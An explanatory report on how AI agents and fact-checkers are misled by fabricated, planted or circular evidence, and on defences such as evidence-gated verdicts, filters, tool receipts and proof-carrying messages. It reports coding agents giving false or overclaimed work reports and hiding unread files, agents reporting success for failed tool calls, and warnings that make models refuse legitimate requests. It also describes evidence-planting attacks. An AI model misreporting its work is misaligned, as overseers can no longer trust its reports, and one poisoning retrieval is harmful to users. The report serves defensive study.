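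Qwen-Turbo's belief in the false claims was on average 23% stronger when it reasoned before answering. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on whatever premises they receive and prioritise a coherent story over their existing knowledge, but they compared results with and without reasoning in only one model. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) fed false information to 14 models through their tools. They tested two Qwen models both with and without reasoning, and both adopted less of the false information when reasoning. Developers shouldn't assume that reasoning will make a checker either more or less resistant to false information.

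The case that larger models are more gullible is even weaker. Qwen2.5-72B ended with higher scores than Qwen2.5-32B, but its scores started higher and rose less.

### What this says about checkers

None of the models in MisBelief could search, so the test measures judgement without retrieval. The instructions also asked for a belief score based on the evidence provided. A model might reasonably have read this as asking whether the evidence supported the claim, and the fabricated evidence did support it.

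It can be reasonable to believe a claim more after reading evidence for it, as a good judge would if the claim were true and the evidence honest. Every claim in MisBelief was false, so the results don't show whether the models could tell honest evidence from invented evidence. But they do show that a checker offers little protection if it reads only the sender's evidence.

Wan and colleagues also tested whether the change in belief affected GPT-5's advice. They wrote 800 everyday questions related to the claims, using only cases in which the evidence had already misled GPT-5. The evidence changed 29% of its recommendations, sometimes from waiting for confirmation to acting at once, and left the rest roughly the same.

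### Does search restore resistance?

A checker with web access could look for the interview itself, or for facts that conflict with it. Zhu, Li and colleagues came close to testing this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) with Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent which searches the web and writes long reports. They gave it 100 research tasks, each with up to five documents supporting a false conclusion, and left its own web search on.

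With three documents that appeared to come from prestigious institutions, 54% of the reports endorsed the false conclusion, compared with 27% with one such document and 8% with three documents from obscure sources. Access to search therefore didn't make the agent resistant, but the study didn't test the agent without search, so it can't show how much search helped.

These falsehoods should have been easier to catch than the ones in MisBelief, because Zhu and colleagues had confirmed from authoritative sources that every conclusion was false. Five other models with web search had also labelled every document misleading when asked to check it. Their record was perfect partly because the researchers kept only documents that all five had rejected, but it still shows that a search could expose them. A model that asks whether a document is true may search for contrary evidence, while a model that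 is writing a report may simply use the document. This is a good argument for using a separate checker.

One test by Yang and colleagues more closely resembles a message between agents. The main agent had to summarise three documents but received only a sub-agent's five-sentence summary of each. When one of the main claims in a summary was false, the 14 models repeated that claim in 40% of cases on average.

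The researchers tried three instructions on six of the models. Telling the agent to compare what it received with its own knowledge reduced adoption from 39% to 29%, but also lowered accuracy on correct summaries from 68% to 64%. Telling it to report conflicts and explain the basis for its answer barely changed adoption, which stayed at 38%. Telling it to verify conflicting information with further tool calls reduced adoption only to 35%, probably because its only tool was the same sub-agent, which had a stored summary to return, so the agent had no independent source to check.

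### What makes a source look trustworthy

The difference between 54% and 8% suggests that much depends on who appears to be speaking. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examined this with 13 open models. Each model read two conflicting descriptions of a fictional person, place or organisation and chose between them. Most models preferred government offices to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred any named source to none.

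All of these sources were fictional, so the models were responding to the names. An attacker who invents evidence can just as easily invent an official source for it. Repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the models' preference for the more credible one, which is another reason not to count several messages with the same claim as separate support. When Schuster and colleagues let the models say that the question couldn't be answered, most still usually chose one source's version, although nothing they had read showed which was right.

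Statistics also make a source persuasive, even when they are impossible. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, had six models estimate a figure from a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed. In one version, a source reported a survey of 2,400 customers with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a retention rate of 75%, the interval should extend on each side by about

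1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. The full interval would be about 3.5 points wide, nearly 60 times the reported width.

When the models reviewed this claim by itself, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases. After questioning it, they still relied on the source about half to three-quarters of the time. Across three subjects, adding impossible statistics increased influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones.

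Giving the models a list of the exact checks to make did not reliably fix this. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such instructions produce blanket scepticism, because models that relied less on the impossible figures also relied less on valid ones. GPT-5.4's results are a little more encouraging than that. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the source with the statistics), its reliance fell by 0.22 for impossible figures and 0.04 for valid ones. For the two open models, however, reliance rose in both cases.

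A guardian agent could avoid some of this difficulty by checking each statistic separately, before reading the rest of the conversation. A short program could do the interval calculation above without any outside source. This check catches evidence that contradicts itself, but a careful liar can report an interval of the right width.

### "Not refuted" and "supported"

If the evidence is consistent and the search finds nothing, the outcome depends on what the checker does by default. It can accept a claim unless something refutes it, or accept it only if something supports it. Suppose an agent that plans deliveries receives this message about an invented town:

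> Marrow Bridge carries the only lorry route to Eastholm port. Inspectors found cracks in two of its supports last week. The county engineer told Eastholm Radio that repairs "can't wait for spring". The bridge closes to lorries on Monday.

The first sentence is true and the sender made up the rest. The two rules give these results.

| Claim | What the search finds | Accept unless refuted | Accept only if supported |
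|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge carries the only lorry route | Maps and the port's website confirm it | Accepted | Accepted |
| Inspectors found cracks | Nothing about an inspection | Accepted | Not enough evidence |
| The engineer spoke to Eastholm Radio | The station exists, but no interview turns up | Accepted | Not enough evidence |
| The bridge closes on Monday | No notice of a closure | Accepted | Not enough evidence |

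Under the first rule, the planner cancels Monday's deliveries. Under the second, it learns that nothing outside the message confirms the closure, and it can ask the county before acting. But the second rule would give an honest warning the same verdict if the county really had decided on the closure an hour earlier, because the search would have found the same things.

The second rule also fails if the checker counts the sender's evidence as support. The radio quotation does support the claim of a closure, so an entailment model would correctly classify it as support. The checker needs to treat the quotation as another claim to verify. Splitting a message into atomic claims makes this easier, as long as the checker records which passages came from the sender.

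Models can switch from one rule to the other without acknowledging the change. In an example from Wan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 reviewed invented evidence that an eclipse would disrupt mobile phones. The evidence cited interviews on a national television channel. GPT-4.1 responded that it couldn't verify the interviews without seeing the broadcast, but still concluded that the evidence appeared authentic.

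Training may encourage this habit. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) points out that developers usually train checkers on claims with complete evidence, so checkers are not penalised for keeping a verdict when the evidence is missing. It proposes removing the decisive sentence from some training examples and penalising the model if its verdict stays the same. Using a larger model is unlikely to help on its own. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier work in which large models tended to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when they had too little information.

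A developer can also enforce the rule outside the model. Pavlíček and colleagues distinguish between a judge that chooses "not enough evidence" and a validation rule that overrides the judge's verdict. When checking an agent's message, such a rule could reject any "supported" verdict that isn't based on at least one passage from outside the message.

### When silence counts against a claim

A checker can make the opposite mistake and treat an empty search as proof that a claim is false. *LLMpedia* (2026), which has a language model write an encyclopedia from memory, instructs its fact-checker to return "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim. Without this rule, a simple judge would count gaps in the evidence as factual errors.

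Zhu and colleagues allow an exception. They accepted that something did not exist if it was missing from an authoritative record that should have listed every case, but not if a general web search merely failed to find it. The reason is easiest to see with odds:

odds that the claim is true, after the search = odds before × P(silence if true) / P(silence if false).

Suppose 2% of messages like the one about the bridge are false, so the odds that this one is true are 49 to 1 before the checker searches. The county's website lists 95% of real closures by the time the checker looks, and never lists invented ones. A missing entry then reduces the odds to 49 × 0.05, or 2.45 to 1, so there is still a 71% chance that the closure is real. If the website listed 99.9% of real closures, that chance would fall below 5%. A checker should therefore know how complete a record is before it treats a missing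 entry as a refutation.

Human fact-checkers often face the same problem. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) notes that false stories tend to spread where no credible source has yet answered the question. Professionals then challenge the claim's assumptions or show that it came from an unreliable source, such as a satirical article. A checker could similarly trace the evidence to its source. *CiteAudit* (2026), for example, checks separately whether a cited scientific paper exists. In the bridge example, the checker could ask Eastholm Radio whether it broadcast the interview. Confirming that a source exists isn't enough, though, because an invented quotation can cite a real station or paper.

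### Warning about intent

Wan and colleagues propose a defence called Deceptive Intent Shielding, which doesn't need to prove the evidence false. A second model, the analyst, first reads the claim and its evidence. It explains how the evidence might change people's beliefs and adds a warning, which the judging model reads before the evidence.

With GPT-4.1 as the analyst, GPT-5's average belief in the hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. The next table shows the share of hard claims that each judging model recognised as false, which the researchers defined as a score of 3 or lower.

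| Judging model | No evidence | Evidence, no warning | Warning from GPT-4.1 | Warning from GPT-5 | Warning from Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 26% | 64% | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 20% | 61% | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96% | 17% | 65% | 44% | 40% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 96% | 29% | 74% | 55% | 50% |

The warnings helped every model, but none recovered fully. GPT-4.1, which had also written the evidence, was the best analyst. Wan and colleagues suggest that a model may be especially good at recognising the kind of deception it produces. If so, a defender who doesn't know which model the attacker used should expect results closer to the last two columns.

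The larger problem is that the researchers tested the warnings only on false claims, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. It could be very high, because they told the analyst to warn about evidence that implied the claim was true, and honest evidence for a true claim does that too. They also report that GPT-5 identified about 99% of the invented evidence as supporting its claim, but this shows that a model can tell which side evidence supports, not that it can recognise deception.

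One of their examples shows the risk to honest but unusual claims. It falsely claimed that X-rays of a portrait had revealed Bonnie Prince Charlie, the eighteenth-century claimant to the British throne, to be a woman in disguise. The analyst warned that the scientific language made the story more credible, which is a point about persuasion. But it also said that the claim had no scholarly support and that reputable sources didn't report such findings. It hadn't searched, so it was relying on what it already knew and on how unlikely the story seemed. It could have given much the same warning about a real discovery announced that morning.

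Other findings on inferring intent are mixed. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) reports that reasoning about malicious intent helped models detect disinformation in several collections and languages. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined a Mistral model's explanations and found that the model seldom reasoned about intent. It mostly judged the texts' factual accuracy, and it labelled some truthful texts deceptive because of supposed errors or inconsistencies.

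Simpler warnings can also stop models from carrying out legitimate requests. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 196 false notices that asked for an action, such as a payment or a change of schedule, and on a legitimate counterpart for each. A general warning reduced the share of harmful requests that Gemini-3.6-Flash carried out from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate ones from 89% to 48%. At those rates, if 20 notices in 1,000 were false, the warning would prevent about four harmful actions and about 400 legitimate ones. The effect varied between models. For Gemma-2-27B, harmful actions fell from 72% to 52%, while legitimate ones fell only from 99% to 92%.

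Lower belief doesn't guarantee safer behaviour either. Without a warning, the models in the same study carried out between 27% and 99% of the false requests they had just rated untrustworthy. This seriously limits a defence that works by lowering belief scores, and is another reason to hold back doubtful messages.

When the truth is available, a specific correction seems to work better than general suspicion. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested live networks in which some agents promoted invented claims through messages and articles. Targeted refutations and corrections from the platform reduced acceptance of the claims more than general precautions. In the best case, acceptance fell from 84.4% to 27.8%.

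A guardian has no correction to offer for a claim like the bridge closure, but it could report that it found no confirmation outside the message. This describes the evidence without accusing the sender. Such a report may have little effect. When Yang and colleagues labelled false search results as having low reliability, agents' average adoption of them fell only from 75% to 70%. Hu's safety monitors responded less consistently to authorisations marked "unverified".

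## Retrieval that finds planted, missing or circular evidence

A checker that ignores the sender's evidence and does its own search still depends on what the search returns. Ou and colleagues showed that rewording a claim can spoil the search. Even a well-aimed search can mislead the checker if someone has planted false pages, if hardly anyone has written about the subject, or if the pages only repeat the claim it is checking.

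### Planted evidence

Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, measured how planted text affects three checkers built for FEVER. They used GROVER, an early model for writing fake news, to write ten articles per claim, and added these to the Wikipedia text that the checkers searched. Wikipedia either refuted the claims or lacked the evidence to settle them, so the test could show whether planted text gets such claims accepted, but not whether it gets supported claims rejected. The table shows the checkers' accuracy.

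| Checker | Clean evidence | One planted sentence | All planted articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 73.1% | 34.8% | 28.6% |
| KGAT | 70.8% | 34.1% | 29.0% |
| MLA | 75.9% | 60.9% | 51.9% |

The planted text made up about 16% of the enlarged collection, but most of the damage came from the first planted sentence that a checker read. The damage was greatest for claims without any real evidence. CorefBERT's accuracy fell from 72% to 18% on claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted, and from 74% to 40% on claims that Wikipedia refuted.

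Ordinary web pages did much less harm. When Du and colleagues added 74 million news documents instead, accuracy fell by only about three points, mainly because few of the documents addressed the claims. GROVER had an advantage because it worked from the exact wording of each claim, which it copied outright about a fifth of the time. A real attacker may not know how an agent will phrase a claim.

Those checkers are old, and they judged each claim as a whole. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked two newer ones, DEFAME and InFact, which use a language model (here GPT-4o-mini) to break a claim into smaller questions and search for each answer. The claims came from AVeriTeC, and each had its own collection of about 823 pieces of evidence. The study kept only claims that a checker had judged correctly, then planted evidence for the opposite verdict. The next table shows how often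 the verdict flipped from supported to refuted or the reverse, so it combines evasion with sabotage.

| Checker | Planted items equal to 1% of the clean evidence | Equal to 8% | 1%, with a clustering filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 42.4% | 63.6% | 26.0% |
| InFact | 46.0% | 59.9% | 26.6% |
| Simple checker, no smaller questions | 43.4% | 65.7% | not given |

At the 1% level, the average claim had about eight planted items. Some verdicts might have changed anyway, because a checker's answers vary between runs and the researchers had selected claims that it got right the first time. But planting a bare statement that the claim was true or false flipped only 15% to 18% of DEFAME's and InFact's verdicts, so the content of the evidence clearly mattered.

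Breaking a claim into questions gives some protection. One claim was that Sean Connery had written a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A planted quotation from his friends might support the claim as a whole, but a checker that asks who first published the story can find that it came from Scoopertino, a satirical website. An older attack that targeted only whole claims flipped 57% of the simple checker's verdicts at the 8% level, compared with 42% for DEFAME and 45% for InFact. The attack by He and colleagues also targeted the smaller questions, which removed most of this advantage.

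The checkers' explanations also helped the attack. When He and colleagues stopped using them to decide which questions got the most planted evidence, the attack's success rate at the 1% level fell to about 34% for both checkers. Publishing a guardian agent's reasoning is therefore risky, even if the sender of the claim never sees it.

Planted items can make up most of the evidence even at the 1% level, because the checker reads only the top search results. They accounted for 65% of the evidence DEFAME retrieved at that level and 95% at the 8% level. The open web contains far more pages than these collections, so an attacker would need to plant a much smaller share of it, but those pages would have to outrank more competitors. The experiment doesn't show how hard that would be.

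### Filters for planted text

He and colleagues tried three defences. Rewording the claim before checking it reduced the attack's success rate at the 1% level only to 39%. The second defence looks for high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly, but the planted passages were about as predictable as the genuine ones. The third, a clustering filter that removes groups of unusually similar passages, worked best, but both checkers still gave wrong verdicts, such as "not enough evidence", on 47% of the claims.

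In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) developed a filter called GLAD. They planted machine-written sentences in two collections of web reports, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW. These sentences made up 3.1% of RAWFC and 7.4% of LIAR-RAW, but took up to 35% of the places in the search results. In single runs, they reduced the checker's F1 score by up to 15% on RAWFC and 47% on LIAR-RAW.

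However, the researchers planted sentences only in the checker's training evidence. In the final test, the checker searched a clean collection. The results therefore show how badly a checker performs after learning from contaminated evidence. They are only indirect evidence of how well GLAD would protect a checker that finds a planted page while judging a message.

GLAD retrieves 20 sentences and keeps the ten that look least suspicious. One of its two signals is how much a sentence resembles the others, measured as

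coherence(i) = (1/19) · Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ),

where vᵢ is the list of numbers that represents sentence i, cos measures how similar two such lists are, and the sum runs over the other 19 sentences. A low value counts as suspicious. The second signal is how far a sentence's vocabulary lies from that of the largest group of sentences. The table gives average F1 scores over five runs with two search models.

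| Collection and search model | Clean | Contaminated | Contaminated, with GLAD | Planted sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 | 85% |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 86% |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 72% |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 | 70% |

On LIAR-RAW, GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the lost score. A filter that discarded ten of the 20 sentences at random would remove about half of the planted ones, so the figures in the last column are less impressive than they look. On clean collections, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012. It might do more harm on a claim that only one page can settle, since it could easily discard that page.

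The two successful filters rely on opposite assumptions. The clustering filter flags passages that resemble each other too much, while GLAD flags those that resemble the rest too little. GLAD's assumption fails when most of the passages are planted. Suppose a search returns three planted passages and two honest ones, with a similarity of 0.9 between passages from the same side and 0.6 between passages from opposite sides. Each planted passage then has an average similarity of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.75 to the others, and each honest one has (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.675. By this signal, GLAD would discard the honest passages first. This could realistically happen, since the items that He and colleagues planted were often in the majority for DEFAME. The clustering filter can fail when passages are honest, since honest reports of the same event may also closely resemble each other.

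Qazi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about GLAD, and they used a small checking model. A survey of the wider field, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), concludes that current defences are still insufficient against several kinds of planted evidence, including attacks that need only one document. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that one sentence caused most of the damage.

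### Missing evidence

A planted page is most effective when no other pages address the same question. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) reports that a BBC journalist showed this in February 2026 with a single false post. The journalist, Thomas Germain, said in Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had written on his personal website that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim to people who asked about it.

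Nobody had written that Germain was not a champion hot-dog eater, so a search could find his page but nothing that contradicted it. The stricter rule in the bridge example accepts a claim only if something outside the message supports it. That rule would not have helped here, because Germain's page was outside the message and supported the claim.

Southern (2026) reports a similar result in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. Researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. One possible reason is that the made-up concept had no competing pages.

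Retrieval works better against well-known falsehoods. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested AI tools on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than ordinary search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Journalists have often already rebutted this kind of propaganda, so a search can find their rebuttals.

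Thin coverage can also cost people money. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands. Risky shopping sites, such as ones that impersonated a real retailer, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. They appeared most often in answers about smaller brands. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. The chatbots were answering questions, not checking claims, but a checker that used the same search results might well approve a purchasing agent's choice of a risky shop.

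Du and colleagues point out that a checker has to judge claims about breaking news from the first reports, which may contain the same misinformation as the claim. Waiting for better reports would help, but the receiving agent may need to act at once. A guardian could record the time of each verdict and recheck the claim later, which would at least limit how long an early mistake stays in the team's records.

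Outdated pages are more likely to make a checker reject something true. Suppose an agent reports that version 3 of a software library came out this morning. A search may return 20 pages that name version 2 as the latest, all correct when written. A checker that counted pages would reject the claim. It would do better to compare dates and look for the library's official release page, but many pages have no reliable date, and ignoring all of those may leave it with little evidence.

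### Circular evidence

Evidence is circular if it comes from the claim it is supposed to support. A team of agents can produce such evidence just by keeping records. If one agent accepts a false claim and writes it into a shared log, a checker that later searches the log may treat that entry as independent support.

Ju and colleagues tested the first half of this process. After their group chats, they stored every message in a searchable collection, together with messages from hundreds of chats about other facts. They then questioned agents that could search the collection but no longer had the original conversation in context. Each agent received the one, three, five or ten most relevant messages. The table compares these agents' answers on the first set of facts (CounterFact) with those of unaltered agents in the live chat.

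| Model | False answer, live chat | False answer, stored chat | Correct answer, stored chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 42% | 27–41% | 20–29% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 38% | 37–40% | 18–29% |
| Gemma 7B | 51% | 39–51% | 12–15% |

The false claims were thus nearly as influential in storage as in conversation. On the second collection of facts, the rates were lower, at 19% to 32%. Reading more messages didn't help the agents notice the error. Vicuna gave the false answer 27% of the time after reading one message and about 41% after reading ten. The extra relevant messages came from the same conversation, in which several agents had already repeated the claim, which may explain the increase.

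These are small models from 2024 or earlier that often didn't know the facts. They were answering questions, with no instruction to check anything and no other source to consult. A current model with web access would probably do much better on a famous athlete's sport, but would have less of an advantage on a claim that only the team's own records mention.

### How one source becomes three

Suppose somebody posts on a blog that Marrow Bridge, the invented crossing on the road to Eastholm port, will close to lorries on Monday. A research agent reads the post and notes the closure in the team's log. A second agent reads the log and publishes a travel notice on the company's website. A checker then searches for evidence and finds the blog post, the log entry and the travel notice.

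| What the checker finds | Apparent source | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| "Marrow Bridge will close on Monday" | A local blogger | Unknown |
| "Bridge closure confirmed for Monday" | The team's research log | The blog |
| "Expect delays from Monday" | A haulage company | The log, and so the blog |

Suppose the checker starts with even odds that the closure is real, and that a report like this is four times as likely to appear if the closure is real as if it is not. If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four:

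odds after n independent reports = odds before × 4ⁿ.

Only the blogger's report counts as evidence, because the log and the travel notice would have appeared whether or not the blogger was right. The odds that the closure is real are therefore 4 to 1, or 80%. A checker that accepts claims at 95% would keep looking at that point, but it would approve the closure if it treated the three reports as independent, because the odds would then be 64 to 1, or 98.5%. The research agent made this worse by rewriting an unsourced statement as a "confirmed" closure.

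The same thing can happen on the public web. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would pick it up. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer-reviewed) about it in early 2024. At least one preprint stated that the whole paper was made up. Yet by that April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini and ChatGPT also treated it as real.

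Then a peer-reviewed article cited the condition as real. Osmanovic Thunström said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that this citation made the models take bixonimania more seriously, though she offers no measurement of that effect. To a checker, the journal looks like a second and better source, although everything it reported about the disease came from her. The preprint server has since removed both papers, but that doesn't remove the journal's citation.

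When a Business Insider reporter tried to replace Germain as champion with an article of her own, the AI tool she tested kept naming him. He suspects this was because other pages had repeated his story by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, a search system may have counted his debunking as further support for the claim. A checker that reads the whole article should be able to tell that it debunks the claim, but one that counts search results or reads only short snippets may not.

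Copies of a claim can also look like different kinds of evidence. Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, describes an experiment in which Reddit users invented a story that US Vice President JD Vance had bitten Donald Trump and given him rabies. Fake posts, screenshots and a mock website helped the story get past AI search tools' filters. *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, from Tom's Guide, reports that the search company's AI even announced that Trump had died. Requiring several types of source would have offered little protection, since the same group had produced them all.

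### Defences and their cost in coverage

The simplest defence is to search only a trusted collection. This would have excluded Germain's website and the blog about Marrow Bridge. But the checker can then no longer settle claims about small companies, local events or anything very recent, and has to return "not enough evidence" for many true messages. AVeriTeC's evidence came from nearly 400,000 web sources, including sites where anybody can post. Excluding those sites would make it harder to plant evidence, but some of them may hold the only first-hand account of an event.

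A trusted collection can also contain errors. Du and colleagues mention that the Croatian edition of Wikipedia had a nationalist bias for at least ten years, and that employees of a medical device company edited articles to favour treatments that used its product. When they added a reworded version of the claim to a relevant Wikipedia article, CorefBERT's accuracy fell from 73% to 33%, about as much as when they planted whole new articles. A developer can reduce this risk by using an older, reviewed copy of the collection, but that copy will be out of date.

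Source ratings are more flexible, because the checker can still read a low-rated page and give it less weight. But ratings based on the type of source are easy to exploit. Osmanovic Thunström invented a university and a researcher because such sources rank highly, and a system that favoured peer-reviewed journals would have given a high rating to the article that cited her fake disease. A publisher's record of accuracy is probably a better guide, but the checker has to confirm that the page belongs to that publisher, because some of the shopping sites in Podqi's test imitated real retailers.

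Relying on source ratings loses the most coverage where coverage is already thin. A new website or a small radio station has no record to rate, even if it is the only outlet that sent someone to look at the bridge. A checker could still use such a source but require a second, independent one before it returns "supported". The team would then wait longer for some true claims to be confirmed, and many local stories never get a second report.

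The most direct way to deal with circular evidence is to trace copies to their origin. In the bridge example, the checker would follow the travel notice to the log and the log to the blog, then count all three as one source. Current models can sometimes do this. When a reporter pressed ChatGPT for real information on the hot-dog contest, it replied that the story came mainly from "a single misleading or humorous source", according to Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. By then, though, Germain had revealed the hoax and others had written about it, whereas a tool checking a new false story has much less evidence to use.

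Tracing also works better for some models than for others. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tested six language models on questions with planted evidence. On one set of questions, several open models often gave the planted answer, which makes it possible to find the passage responsible. On a second, more varied set, the models more often gave wrong answers that matched none of the planted passages, so searching the retrieved text for the answer would not reveal what had misled the model.

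Tracing a page to its original source takes extra searches, and many pages don't name their sources. A checker that discards every page it can't trace will lose a lot of honest reporting. It could instead group pages by similar wording, but two reporters who attended the same inspection may use the same phrases, and the checker would then wrongly count them as one source. Even perfect tracing only establishes how many sources there are, so the checker still has to decide whether to believe each original source.

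The last option is to exclude text that agents wrote. Within a team this is fairly easy, because the software can store each message with its author's name. Xie and colleagues' message layer already records who made each claim. On the web it is much harder. Du and colleagues asked people to pick out the machine-written passages from a set of retrieved text. People found only 23.6% of them, and about half of the passages they picked were human-written. The machine-written passages came from a 2019 model. In He and colleagues' later test, the planted text was as predictable as ordinary text, so automatic filters can't detect it by looking for awkward writing either.

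A complete ban would also remove useful information. An agent may have calculated a figure correctly or summarised a long report well, and a decision the team made in a chat may be recorded nowhere else. A more practical rule is to accept a stored message as evidence of what an agent said or decided, but not as evidence that a claim about the outside world is true. The checker can still use the message as a lead. If an agent wrote in the log that the bridge will close and linked to the blog, the checker can open the blog, see that it names no source, and ask the county.

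## Claims that no public source can settle

Much of what agents tell one another concerns their own work or private data, such as "the tests passed", "the customer approved the refund" or "the file lists a price of $120". A web search can't check these claims because nobody has published the answers. The tests may have finished a minute ago on a company's server, and only one agent may have opened the file.

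Agents' reports on their own work are often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files and compared each final report with a log of what the agent had read. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80% of those incomplete runs, its report claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, so simpler work would probably produce fewer false reports.

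Delegation didn't solve the problem. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents, the teams read more files, but 83% to 100% of the reports on incomplete reviews still hid the gap. A lead agent may also pass on a subagent's false report. The researchers quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

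### What could settle a private claim

The evidence exists, but where to find it depends on the claim.

| Message | What could settle it | What might still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The tests passed" | The log of the test run, or a rerun | The tests may not cover the fault |
| "The file lists a price of $120" | The file itself | The price may be out of date |
| "This week's refunds total $840" | A rerun of the calculation | The data may be incomplete |
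| "The customer approved the refund" | A recorded approval, or the customer | The approval may be for a different amount |
| "No emails mention the order" | The log of the search | The agent may have searched for the wrong words |

A log is usually the easiest of these to consult. Rerunning a task can expose an invented result, but it isn't a safe way to check whether a payment happened, because it could make the payment again.

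An ordinary program can check some claims about an agent's actions against a log. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks mechanically whether an agent called a tool and what inputs it gave, and sends claims that need interpretation to a separate faithfulness checker. The system confirms that a call happened by looking at the log entries cited for the claim, but it has to search all the recorded calls to confirm that a call never happened.

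The agent must not be able to write the log. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes agents that report success after a tool call has timed out, returned an error or never run, and an agent that kept its own log could record the same false success there. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call. If the receipt records three emails and the agent reports five, the checker finds the mismatch.

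Basu tested this with simulated tool results and planted errors. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It added less than 15 milliseconds per response. For agents whose tool calls it can't record, the system reopens cited web pages and reruns calculations. Opening the pages caught 78.4% of invented web addresses.

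These receipts work better within a single organisation than across several. Checking a receipt requires the secret key used to sign it, so anyone who can check a receipt could also forge one.

### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol that lets any recipient check the evidence without a secret key. In the main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A states that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a particular server. B has only A's word for these claims. If A signed the message, B would know who sent it, but the claims could still be false because a compromised agent can sign anything.

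The protocol therefore depends on a signing service that A doesn't control. A submits each tool call to the service, which allows it, refuses it or asks a person. Before A can request refunds, the service asks Alice to approve the exact terms: at most $200, for order 81 only, within the next hour. If she approves, the service signs a permission with those terms.

The service records calls, decisions, approvals and the source of each reported result in a log that A can't change. If A runs the refund tests itself and reports a pass, the log marks the result as A's own claim. If a separate program runs the tests and reports directly to the service, the result counts as independent evidence. Without this distinction, A could put a false report into a genuine log and then cite the log as proof.

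When A writes to B, it attaches the log records behind each claim, and the service signs the whole message. B doesn't need the rest of the log. The service computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, for every record. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains, which it signs. To show that a record belongs to a log of n records, A has to send at most

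⌈log₂ n⌉

other hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is four for the nine-record log in Ghosh's example and 20 for a log of a million records. B recomputes the final hash, which will not match if anyone has altered the record.

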